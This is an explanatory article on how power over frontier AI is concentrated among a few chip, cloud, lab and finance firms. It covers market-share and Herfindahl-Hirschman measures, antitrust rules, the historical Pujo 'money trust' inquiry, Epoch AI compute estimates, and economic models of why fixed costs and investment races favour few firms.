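# Concentration of economic and technological power over AI in a few technology and financial firms

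## What does it mean for a few technology and finance firms to hold power over AI?

Power over AI is concentrated when a small group of technology and financial firms supplies most of the chips, data centres, money and customer access that frontier AI depends on. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and an AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains them. People disagree about how small the group is and what its members can do with their position, partly because "power" covers several things that don't always occur together.

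*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) ranks the top 20 AI firms in a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The top seven, all listed American companies, had more than twice the market value of the other thirteen combined. At the end of 2025, the listed AI giants made up 30 to 40 percent of stock-market value in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. In the United States, they also accounted for 21 percent of capital spending by listed non-financial companies in 2024. These figures cover whole companies, including Apple's phones and Amazon's shops, so they overstate the size of the AI business itself.

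### Who supplies what

Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) divided the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large pre-trained models that others can adapt to many tasks) and applications. Training data matters, but most arguments about concentration are about chips, cloud, models, and applications together with their distribution channels.

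The bottom layer is compute, the processing power of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Nvidia and AMD design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits, while SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make the fast memory the chips need. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix mostly keep to this one layer, but a company with a single product can still have more leverage than one with several if its product is harder to replace.

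Data centres are the next layer above the chips. Their largest owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle. They run their own services on this capacity, and most also rent it to other companies. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

Some AI labs belong to hyperscalers, as Google DeepMind does. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, and Frost and colleagues place them at the frontier of model development but with little presence as sellers of compute or cloud services. Both are trying to build capacity through partnerships and investment deals, but for now a lab can lead in model development and still depend on other companies for its computing infrastructure.

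Other companies have spread across the layers, which economists call vertical integration. Frost and colleagues used the business descriptions in annual filings to find that the big listed American firms each worked in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Their map of the top 20 firms also counts layers in which a company builds only for its own use, so presence on that map is weak evidence of power over anyone else. The claim of concentration is about frontier models and the inputs they need. AI as a whole has many companies, and *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identified 1,246 producers in 32 economies.

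The money comes from a more mixed group:

- Venture investors buy shares in young private companies, often with a board seat attached.
- Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, can write much larger cheques for labs and data centres.
- Banks lend, and they arrange the sale of bonds and shares to others.
- Private credit funds make loans with money from investment funds and insurers, outside the banks and the public bond markets.
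- Index-fund managers such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street put savers' money into every company in an index, so they own shares in competing firms at once (common ownership).

Big technology companies also finance AI firms, which makes it hard to separate "technology" from "finance" in this industry. *Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti in World Commerce Review, cites press figures showing that big technology companies provided 33 percent of the capital raised by AI firms in 2023 and nearly 67 percent of that raised by generative AI firms. These figures cover only one year, early in the boom.

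### Share, market power, control and influence

A firm's market share is its percentage of the sales, users or capacity in a market. Market power is the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. A firm with a large share may have little market power if customers can leave easily and rivals can enter. Its share also depends on how the market is defined.

The outcome of a recent American case depended on how the court defined the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, argued that Meta had illegally protected a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Trends* (2026), the court ruled that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Meta's services and that Meta had no monopoly power in that market. The FTC has appealed. AI markets raise the same problem,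 because it isn't obvious whether a market for frontier models should include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or whether a market for AI chips should include the chips that a hyperscaler makes for itself.

Control of a company is the power to decide for it, for example by electing most of the board, replacing the chief executive or vetoing a sale. It comes from votes, board seats and contract terms that require somebody's consent. Control and market power don't always go together. A founder whose shares carry extra votes may have complete control of a company that has no market power, while a chip supplier might be able to charge a lab almost anything and still have no say in which models the lab releases. Much of the argument about AI concerns cases in between, where a lender or a cloud company can make a decision very expensive for a lab but has no right to make that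 decision itself.

These firms also influence which technology gets built, a broader kind of power that is harder to measure. Frost and colleagues write that the AI giants can now set the direction of research and the terms on which others get critical inputs. As part of their evidence, they report that among recent deals by AI producers, the big listed American firms accounted for nearly 70 percent of those in AI models, about a third of those in applications and in infrastructure, and 15 percent of those in compute. These figures leave out venture funds, so the 70 percent is not a share of all the money going into models. It does suggest that developers with an unusual approach to AI have few corporate backers to turn to if these firms aren't interested. It is difficult to say how much that matters, because nobody can observe the systems that other backers would have paid for.

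The bulletin also describes the giants as competing fiercely. They can compete on price and quality even while they all invest in the same kind of system.

### Measuring concentration

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one firm at 70 percent and three at 10 percent scores 5,200, even though it also has four firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is just under two for this last market.

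American antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers between competitors. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines had set those thresholds at 200 and 2,500, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, and the 2023 version restored the 1992 levels. For example, if two of seven equal firms merge, the HHI rises from about 1,429 to about 1,837, which is above the current threshold but well below the 2010 one.

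The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines. The FTC announced in February 2025 that they remained in effect, and The Global Legal Post's *United States* (July 2026), a guide to merger control, reports that they still apply, although the agencies have left room to revise them later. The guidelines guide the agencies but do not bind the courts.

Courts have a related rule from the 1963 Supreme Court case *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*, which presumes harm when a merger creates a firm with 30 percent or more of a market. According to The Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026), a notice for a debate among antitrust specialists, defenders value the rule's predictability and its efficiency in stopping harmful mergers. Critics say it relies on outdated economics and puts a heavy burden on companies based on thin evidence.

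These tests have two large gaps when applied to AI. They apply to mergers, so a company that reaches 80 percent of a market by selling better chips triggers no presumption. The HHI also measures one market at a time, so it can't capture a tie between a chip supplier and a lab that the supplier helps fund. Estimates of current shares in each layer are useful, but they leave out much of what people worry about.

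### Accountability

Whether power over AI is dangerous depends partly on whether anyone can call its holders to account. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the usually vague word "accountability" a meaning narrow enough to check. An actor is accountable if it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or auditor, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

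Scholars have argued over whether accountability requires possible consequences, and some would accept reporting and debate as enough. Bovens disagreed, arguing that an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose bad conduct and leave parliament to act on it. Openness alone doesn't count as accountability, because publishing a document doesn't oblige anyone in particular to examine it. Consultation doesn't count either, because it happens before a decision and accountability comes after.

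Bovens's test of accountability applies well to private companies, although he was writing about European Union officials and companies don't owe the public an explanation in the way that officials do. A lab that publishes a report on the risks of its new model has given an explanation, but this amounts to accountability only if an outside body can question the report, reach a verdict and impose consequences. A customer can impose a consequence by cancelling a contract, but usually has no right to an explanation first.

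### The money trust

Technology and finance have concentrated together before. In the early twentieth century, American railways, steelmakers, and electricity and telephone companies needed enormous sums of money, and a few New York banks arranged most of the largest financings. Critics called these banks the "money trust". In 1912, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Banking and Currency, led by Arsène Pujo of Louisiana, began investigating them.

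The Pujo Committee, as people came to call it, counted interlocking directorships, which arise when the same people or firms hold seats on the boards of several companies. It took the partners of J. P. Morgan & Co., the directors of the trust companies they controlled, and the directors of the First National Bank and the National City Bank. It then added up the seats these people held. Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, reprinted the result in *Other People's Money and How the Bankers Use It* (1913):

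| Kind of corporation | Corporations | Directorships | Resources or capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and trust companies | 34 | 118 | $2.679 billion |
| Insurance companies | 10 | 30 | $2.293 billion |
| Transportation systems | 32 | 105 | $11.784 billion |
| Producing and trading companies | 24 | 63 | $3.339 billion |
| Public utilities | 12 | 25 | $2.150 billion |
| Total | 112 | 341 | $22.245 billion |

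Brandeis thought the total was too low because it omitted 56 sizeable corporations with Morgan allies on their boards, companies where the bankers acted through stand-ins, and many subsidiaries. But the total may also overstate the bankers' power. It adds the assets of banks to the capital of railways, although banks may have held some of the railways' securities. And an average of three seats on a board links the bankers to a company but may fall well short of control over it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) acknowledges that Morgan's own testimony conflicted with the committee's conclusion.

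Besides board seats, the committee traced bank mergers, shareholdings and joint underwriting, in which banks together guarantee the sale of new securities. It also described a rule of "banking ethics" under which no bank would offer better terms to win a client from another. The encyclopedia entry *Pujo Committee* quotes the committee's conclusion that there was a "vast and growing concentration of control of money and credit" in a few hands. But the committee had to submit an incomplete report because banks refused to hand over information and the president declined to order the comptroller of the currency to obtain it. By Bovens's test, the committee was a forum that could not compel a full explanation.

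Brandeis argued that the bankers' power came less from their ability or their own wealth than from what he called "Combination". They directed the public's deposits and insurance premiums into companies on whose boards they sat, and those companies then brought them more business. Because almost no large enterprise could go ahead without their approval, they could charge a toll on capital. Brandeis's objection to monopoly concerned which technology gets built as well as prices. He considered the loss of competition a worse harm than the toll because, in his view, monopoly "arrests development" and so prevents costs from falling.

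Legislation followed quickly. DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, credits the investigation with the creation of the Federal Reserve, the Clayton Antitrust Act's ban on interlocking directorships and the founding of the FTC. This somewhat overstates the investigation's role, because the financial panic of 1907 had already prompted efforts at banking reform. The ban is still in force as Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. The main threshold for 2026 is about $54.4 million in capital, according to Mondaq.

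Today's AI companies are instead linked mostly through supply contracts, minority shareholdings and loans, which Section 8 does not cover unless competitors also share a director or officer. The source of funding is often different too. Morgan and his allies channelled the public's savings into industry, whereas a hyperscaler or chip company may invest its own profits in a lab that then becomes its customer. The bankers had an understanding not to compete for each other's clients, and the BIS research contains no evidence of a similar pact among the largest AI companies. But a lab may now have one company as its supplier, shareholder and rival, which a count of board seats would not show.

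## How concentrated is the AI industry, layer by layer?

The AI industry is much more concentrated in some layers than in others. TSMC collects nearly three-quarters of the revenue from making chips for other companies, while Amazon, the largest cloud company, has about a quarter of the cloud market. How concentrated the industry appears also depends on the measure used, because a company can own a great deal of computing power without using most of it for frontier AI, and a leading lab can own almost none.

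### Chip design and manufacture

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, a short market summary that relies on secondhand figures, puts its share at roughly 70 to 86 percent, depending on whether one counts revenue or units and which chips are included. It cites an estimate of about 81 percent for 2026 from the market researcher IDC.

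Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures chip sales in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales up to the end of 2025 at over 13 million H100-equivalents, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales by all chip designers at roughly 20 million. On these figures, Nvidia's share was about two-thirds.

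Google accounts for more than half of the remainder. It designs its own chips, called TPUs, which made up nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. Their share is much smaller when measured by revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid only about $12–13 billion for its TPUs in 2025, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue was around $200 billion. Until 2026, other companies could rent TPUs from Google but not buy them, so the higher estimates of Nvidia's share were probably more accurate for anyone who wanted to buy chips.

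A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), TSMC took 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4 percent. TSMC's share was a record for the company, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts it at 73 percent. Both estimates include chips for phones, cars and household electronics, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher.

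A broader definition of the market gives TSMC a much lower share. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected TSMC to reach 44 percent in 2026, using an IDC definition that also counts companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips. That definition makes sense for a study of chipmaking as a whole, but the narrower one is more relevant to Nvidia, because a factory that another company fills with its own products can't make Nvidia's chips.

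TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung brought chips made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. TSMC hasn't yet lost much business as a result. TrendForce found that customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity in the two preceding generations, and Zeng reported that the company had raised wafer prices by more than 5 percent. Prices also rise in competitive markets when demand exceeds supply, so the increase is only weak evidence of market power.

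### Cloud computing

The cloud market has three large companies instead of one. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put Amazon, Microsoft and Google at a combined 63 percent of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61 percent two years earlier. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported the same firm's figures for the following year:

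| Company | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The combined share of the top three fell back to 61 percent, so it has hardly changed in three years. Google took market share mostly from Amazon, although Amazon's cloud sales grew by 39 percent because the whole market grew by 55 percent. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI lab xAI earlier in 2026, joined the list with 3 percent, and Anthropic and CoreWeave joined with 2 percent each.

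These figures cover all cloud services, including many unrelated to AI. Epoch AI thinks the same three companies are almost certainly the largest AI cloud providers too, but doesn't give their shares of that market.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI estimate showed the share rising from about 60 percent to about two-thirds, so the direction is more certain than the exact level. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up nearly 4 million of those (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Meta owned roughly 10 percent of the world total.

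Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI has to infer ownership. It first estimates the total number of chips sold, mainly from chip designers' revenue and average prices. Then it divides Nvidia's sales among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and outside analysts have estimated how that half splits between companies. For 2024, their figures imply that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 11 percent, and Amazon and Google for 8 percent each.

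The researchers then checked these shares against each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom. That seemed implausible, so they raised Meta's share to about 13 percent. They also adjusted for price. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less than other buyers, so a dollar of their spending buys 3 to 6 percent more chips than it would at the average price.

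For custom chips, the researchers simply assign all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei AI chips to Chinese customers. Finally, they run the model many times with randomly varied inputs and report the median and a 90 percent interval.

The estimates for Oracle and AMD are among the weaker ones, because few analysts have covered Oracle's purchases and the split of AMD's sales relies heavily on one firm's figures for 2024. The unit is also rough, since it compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic and ignores differences in memory and software. Two fleets with the same score may not be equally useful.

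The ownership series ends with 2025, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether ownership is becoming more concentrated. In the quarter to January, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own directly. Epoch AI expects about 600,000 of these chips to arrive in 2026, which would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic's estimated total use at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the hyperscalers' capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter, on course for $770 billion over the year.

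### The gap between the United States and China

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, this was less than any one of the top American hyperscalers had, and their share has fallen over time. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, after the United States tightened export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

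The 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Chinese customers had officially bought about 400,000 since 2022, so the illegal trade may well have been larger than the legal one. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 6 and 13 percent. The gap would still be very large, but Chinese labs can use more chips than China's share includes, because some of them rent American chips in data centres abroad.

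### A concentration index for compute

The ownership figures can be put through the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Google had 25 percent and Meta 10 percent, which leaves 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If those three own equal amounts, the sum is:

25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 625 + 100 + 432 = 1,157

Smaller owners add very little to the total. CoreWeave, probably the next largest, had about 4 percent, which adds fewer than 20 points. The total is well below 1,800, the merger guidelines' threshold for a highly concentrated market.

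The equal split is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Google is the largest owner, so none of the other three can have more than 25 percent. The most uneven split possible is 25, 11 and 0 percent, which gives 1,471 points for the five companies. If no company outside the five is bigger than CoreWeave, the remaining 29 percent of compute can add at most about 125 points.

The score is low because five firms share the 71 percent. A single firm with 71 percent would score 5,041. TSMC's foundry share alone contributes 5,256 points. The five cloud companies in the table above together scored 1,435 in 2025 and 1,325 in 2026.

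A low score for compute can be misleading, however. The five owners all buy chips from Nvidia, including Google and Amazon, which also design their own. A lab that switches clouds may therefore still depend on the same chip designer and foundry. The index also counts chips that outsiders cannot rent. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, and Google keeps about half of its AI compute for its own use.

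The index can also stay low after a very large merger. If Google and Meta combined, the new company would own 35 percent of the world's AI compute, but the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 10 = 500 points to about 1,660, still below the threshold. The courts' older 30 percent presumption would apply to that merger if a judge accepted world compute as a market.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have owned almost none of the chips they use, because they rent them from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs were using for research, training and running their models at the end of 2025:

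| Lab | Median, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the most reliable, because the company has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that capacity into a number of chips, based on the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending, was nearly the same.

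The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put its rival's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and a late burst of growth might explain the difference. For DeepMind and Meta's lab, the main uncertainty is how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing which posts and ads people see. The researchers estimate that Meta's lab uses between about a third and four-fifths of Meta's own compute.

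The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold around 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the labs' share was closer to half. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The rest probably went to smaller developers and to work such as recommendation systems, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

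That could change quickly. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent and that these growth rates continue. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

share after *n* years = 20% × (4/3)ⁿ

This gives about 27 percent after one year, 36 after two, 47 after three, 63 after four and 84 after five. The share doubles about every 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)). The original rounds the doubling time to 2.5 years and the five-year share to roughly 80 percent.

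This is an illustration, not a forecast. It extends a couple of years of growth over five more, and in the sixth year the labs would need more compute than exists. Before then, either the labs must slow down or the industry must build much faster. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth after that point would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI's plans already suggest a slowdown. For example, to reach 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold before. Even so, the two labs could come to use far more of the world's compute while the hyperscalers' share of ownership stayed the same.

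### How much competition there is

Shares of model revenue are harder to measure than shares of chips, partly because the labs count revenue differently. When a customer uses Anthropic's models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud. A simple comparison of reported revenue would therefore understate OpenAI's share.

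The rough order of AI companies by sales to businesses is Anthropic, OpenAI, then Google, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Epoch AI agrees with this order but is cautious about Menlo's percentages. Among the general public, OpenAI has around one billion users.

The leading labs' relative positions can change quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Anthropic had ended 2025 with less compute than OpenAI, so having the most chips doesn't guarantee a lab the most customers. In May, Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind the top two labs in agentic coding, where models program on their own, but still competitive.

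All of this competition is within a small group, though, and one member has partly become a supplier to another. SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic all of xAI's first large data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for up to $15 billion a year, together with part of a second. SpaceX is also expanding the second site for its own use, so it still competes with Anthropic while earning money from Anthropic's success.

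Open-weight models put outside pressure on the leading labs. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, they have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Customers who can accept capabilities a few months behind the best therefore have an alternative, which should limit what the labs can charge for anything but their newest models. Open weights do less to weaken companies further down the supply chain, because somebody still has to own or rent the chips that run the models.

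Labs also spread their business over several suppliers. OpenAI already used Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Meta, which owns more chips than OpenAI rents, has signed cloud deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. This makes customers somewhat less dependent on any one supplier, but the same few companies supply most of them.

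Prices are weaker evidence that competition is strong. According to Epoch AI, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. The trend reversed in 2026, and by May the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is that OpenAI and Anthropic bought up capacity faster than the industry could add it. The increase may therefore reflect a shortage more than market power, though smaller developers have to pay the higher price in either case.

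## Why does frontier AI favour a few large firms?

Frontier AI favours a few large firms mainly because a lab has to spend an enormous amount before it can sell anything, but can then serve each extra customer cheaply. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that this pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several could. They argued that competition among less capable models stays intense.

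When Korinek and Vipra first wrote on the subject, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and their paper *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) described the competition as fierce. They still thought the costs favoured concentration. Digital platforms had also gone through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

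### Costs that fall with size

Training a model is a fixed cost that the lab pays once, however many people use the model. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That figure is old, and spending on training compute for frontier systems had been roughly tripling every year. Such estimates also tend to count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

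Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on developing its model and $50 a year on serving each user. With 100 million users, its average cost per user is $100 + $50 = $150. With a billion users, it is $10 + $50 = $60. The larger lab could charge $100 a year and make a good profit, while a smaller rival with an equally good model would lose money at that price.

The larger lab's cost advantage depends on running costs staying low. If users hand over long tasks that cost $500 a year to serve, the two labs' average costs become $600 and $510, and the advantage shrinks from 60 percent to 15 percent.

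Labs also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can both plan a holiday and check code for errors. A company that sells only one of these services has to recover the whole cost of its model from that service. But labs can spread only so far into other industries. A manufacturer, for example, may need a model trained on production records that the manufacturer holds.

Newcomers also have trouble getting the chips and engineers they need to train a model. Chips are in short supply, and skilled engineers prefer to work where they can use plenty of chips. Korinek and Vipra point out that a new lab therefore has to pay a premium to hire people away from the leading labs. Training more engineers takes years, and universities are losing the people who would teach them. The share of AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022.

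Data has also become harder to get. Big technology companies have their users' searches, videos and documents, and they restrict rivals' access to some of this material. Many publishers now block the programs that labs use to collect text from the web. By one count, 79 percent of American news sites block OpenAI's. Early labs could collect much of this text freely, so the restrictions probably hurt latecomers more.

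Using a model also produces data that can improve it, and the improvement may attract more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this effect weaker than the network effects of social media, because a ChatGPT user gains little from other people joining and conversations with users aren't the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that usage data can favour firms that are behind, if the value of additional data falls quickly enough as data accumulates.

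Even if knowledge spreads easily, the market can stay concentrated. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj distinguish between a firm's control over the knowledge it creates and its control over "complementary assets", the specialised infrastructure and capabilities that others need to use that knowledge. They expect tight control over these assets to produce a concentrated market. A newcomer may be able to read how a leading lab trained its model but still be unable to do the same because it can't get the chips.

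### How many firms can break even

A standard model of market entry shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Assume that *n* identical firms each decide how much to sell, that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and that every firm has the same constant cost per extra unit. Before fixed costs, each firm then earns:

V ÷ (n + 1)²

V measures the value of the market, and equals four times what a monopolist would earn before fixed costs. New firms enter as long as they can earn more than the fixed cost F. Entry stops when V ÷ (n + 1)² = F, or:

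n + 1 = √(V/F)

The following figures are hypothetical:

| Market value (V) | Fixed cost (F) | √(V/F) | Firms that break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $360 billion | $10 billion | 6 | 5 |
| $360 billion | $40 billion | 3 | 2 |
| $1,440 billion | $40 billion | 6 | 5 |

When each firm's fixed cost rises to $40 billion, five firms would each earn $10 billion before paying it and lose $30 billion after, so three have to leave. The remaining two each earn $40 billion before the fixed cost, partly because they charge more. In this model, the markup over running costs is twice as high with two firms as with five. If the market then quadruples in value, it can support five firms again.

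The number of firms therefore depends on whether the market grows as fast as the cost of competing in it. If fixed costs tripled every year and the market stayed the same size, the number of firms in the first row would fall from five to two after one year, and to one after two years. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. Revenue is only a rough guide to V, but Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so costs have not obviously grown faster than the market.

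The model also assumes fairly mild price competition. If firms sell nearly identical products and keep undercutting each other, the price falls to marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, and no firm recovers its fixed costs. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the example of a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a second factory opened, both owners would have to sell at marginal cost and neither would earn back their investment.

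In 2024, model prices seemed close to what this kind of competition would produce, and many observers thought the leading labs were barely covering their running costs. Low prices are good for customers but poor evidence that the market will keep as many firms as it has now.

### Competing by spending more

In the last row of the table, the larger market supports three firms again only because the fixed cost stays at $40 billion. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why the fixed cost might rise as the market grows. In some industries, firms win customers by raising their fixed spending, for example on research or advertising. A better product attracts a larger share of the market, and that share is worth more when the market is larger. Each firm therefore has a reason to spend more as the market grows, and the higher fixed cost keeps the larger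 market from supporting more firms.

If competition always pushes each firm's fixed spending (F) up to one-ninth of the market's value (V), then V/F is always 9 and two firms survive whatever the size of the market. Each spends $40 billion when the market is worth $360 billion and $160 billion when it is worth $1,440 billion.

Many theories of competition predict that concentration falls as a market grows. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, a study of Chile, contrasts them with Sutton's result and notes that he tested it on 20 food and drink industries in six developed countries. Sutton (2007), in *Market Structure*, reviewed later research, which economists call the "bounds approach". This approach gives a minimum level of concentration for an industry, so the industry may have fewer firms than that minimum implies.

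Frontier AI fits this theory quite well. Developers have found "scaling laws", regularities that predict how a model's performance improves with the compute used to train it, so a lab can be fairly confident that more spending will buy a better model. The labs also respond to each other quickly. OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival's model took first place on a popular leaderboard.

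New firms can still enter if they have enough money. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three on that leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. The theory also depends on enough customers caring about a better model. If most are satisfied with a cheaper one, a lab that doubles its spending may win very little extra business.

### The investment race

Firms may also overspend because they expect only a few winners. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the five largest hyperscalers are on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment over 2025 and 2026, and their commitments are outpacing their earnings and free cash flow. The report suggests that this partly reflects a belief that a few firms with better technology will dominate the market. BIS economists model this as a contest in which firms invest to win shares of a prize.

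A simplified version with hypothetical numbers shows the logic. Five firms compete for $1,000 billion in revenue, and each firm's share of the revenue equals its share of total investment. If a firm invests *x* and the other four together invest *X*, its profit is:

1,000 × x/(x + X) − x

If four firms each invest $160 billion, the fifth makes the most profit by also investing $160 billion. Each firm then receives $200 billion, for a profit of $40 billion. A firm that halved its investment on its own would make a profit of only about $31 billion. If all five halved their investment, each would make $120 billion, but no single firm can make the others do so.

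The five firms together invest $800 billion to earn $1,000 billion, so the sector's surplus is $200 billion. With only two firms, each would invest $250 billion and the surplus would be $500 billion. Firms invest before they earn revenue, so they can lose money if revenue is lower than expected. If the five firms earn only $500 billion, half of what they expected, the sector loses $300 billion.

The BIS model adds debt and the stakes that AI companies hold in each other. It defines the sector's surplus as revenue minus investment and debt payments. The surplus falls as competition drives investment up, and could turn negative if AI is less productive than expected. In the model's bad scenario, AI is half as productive as expected and some of the financing disappears.

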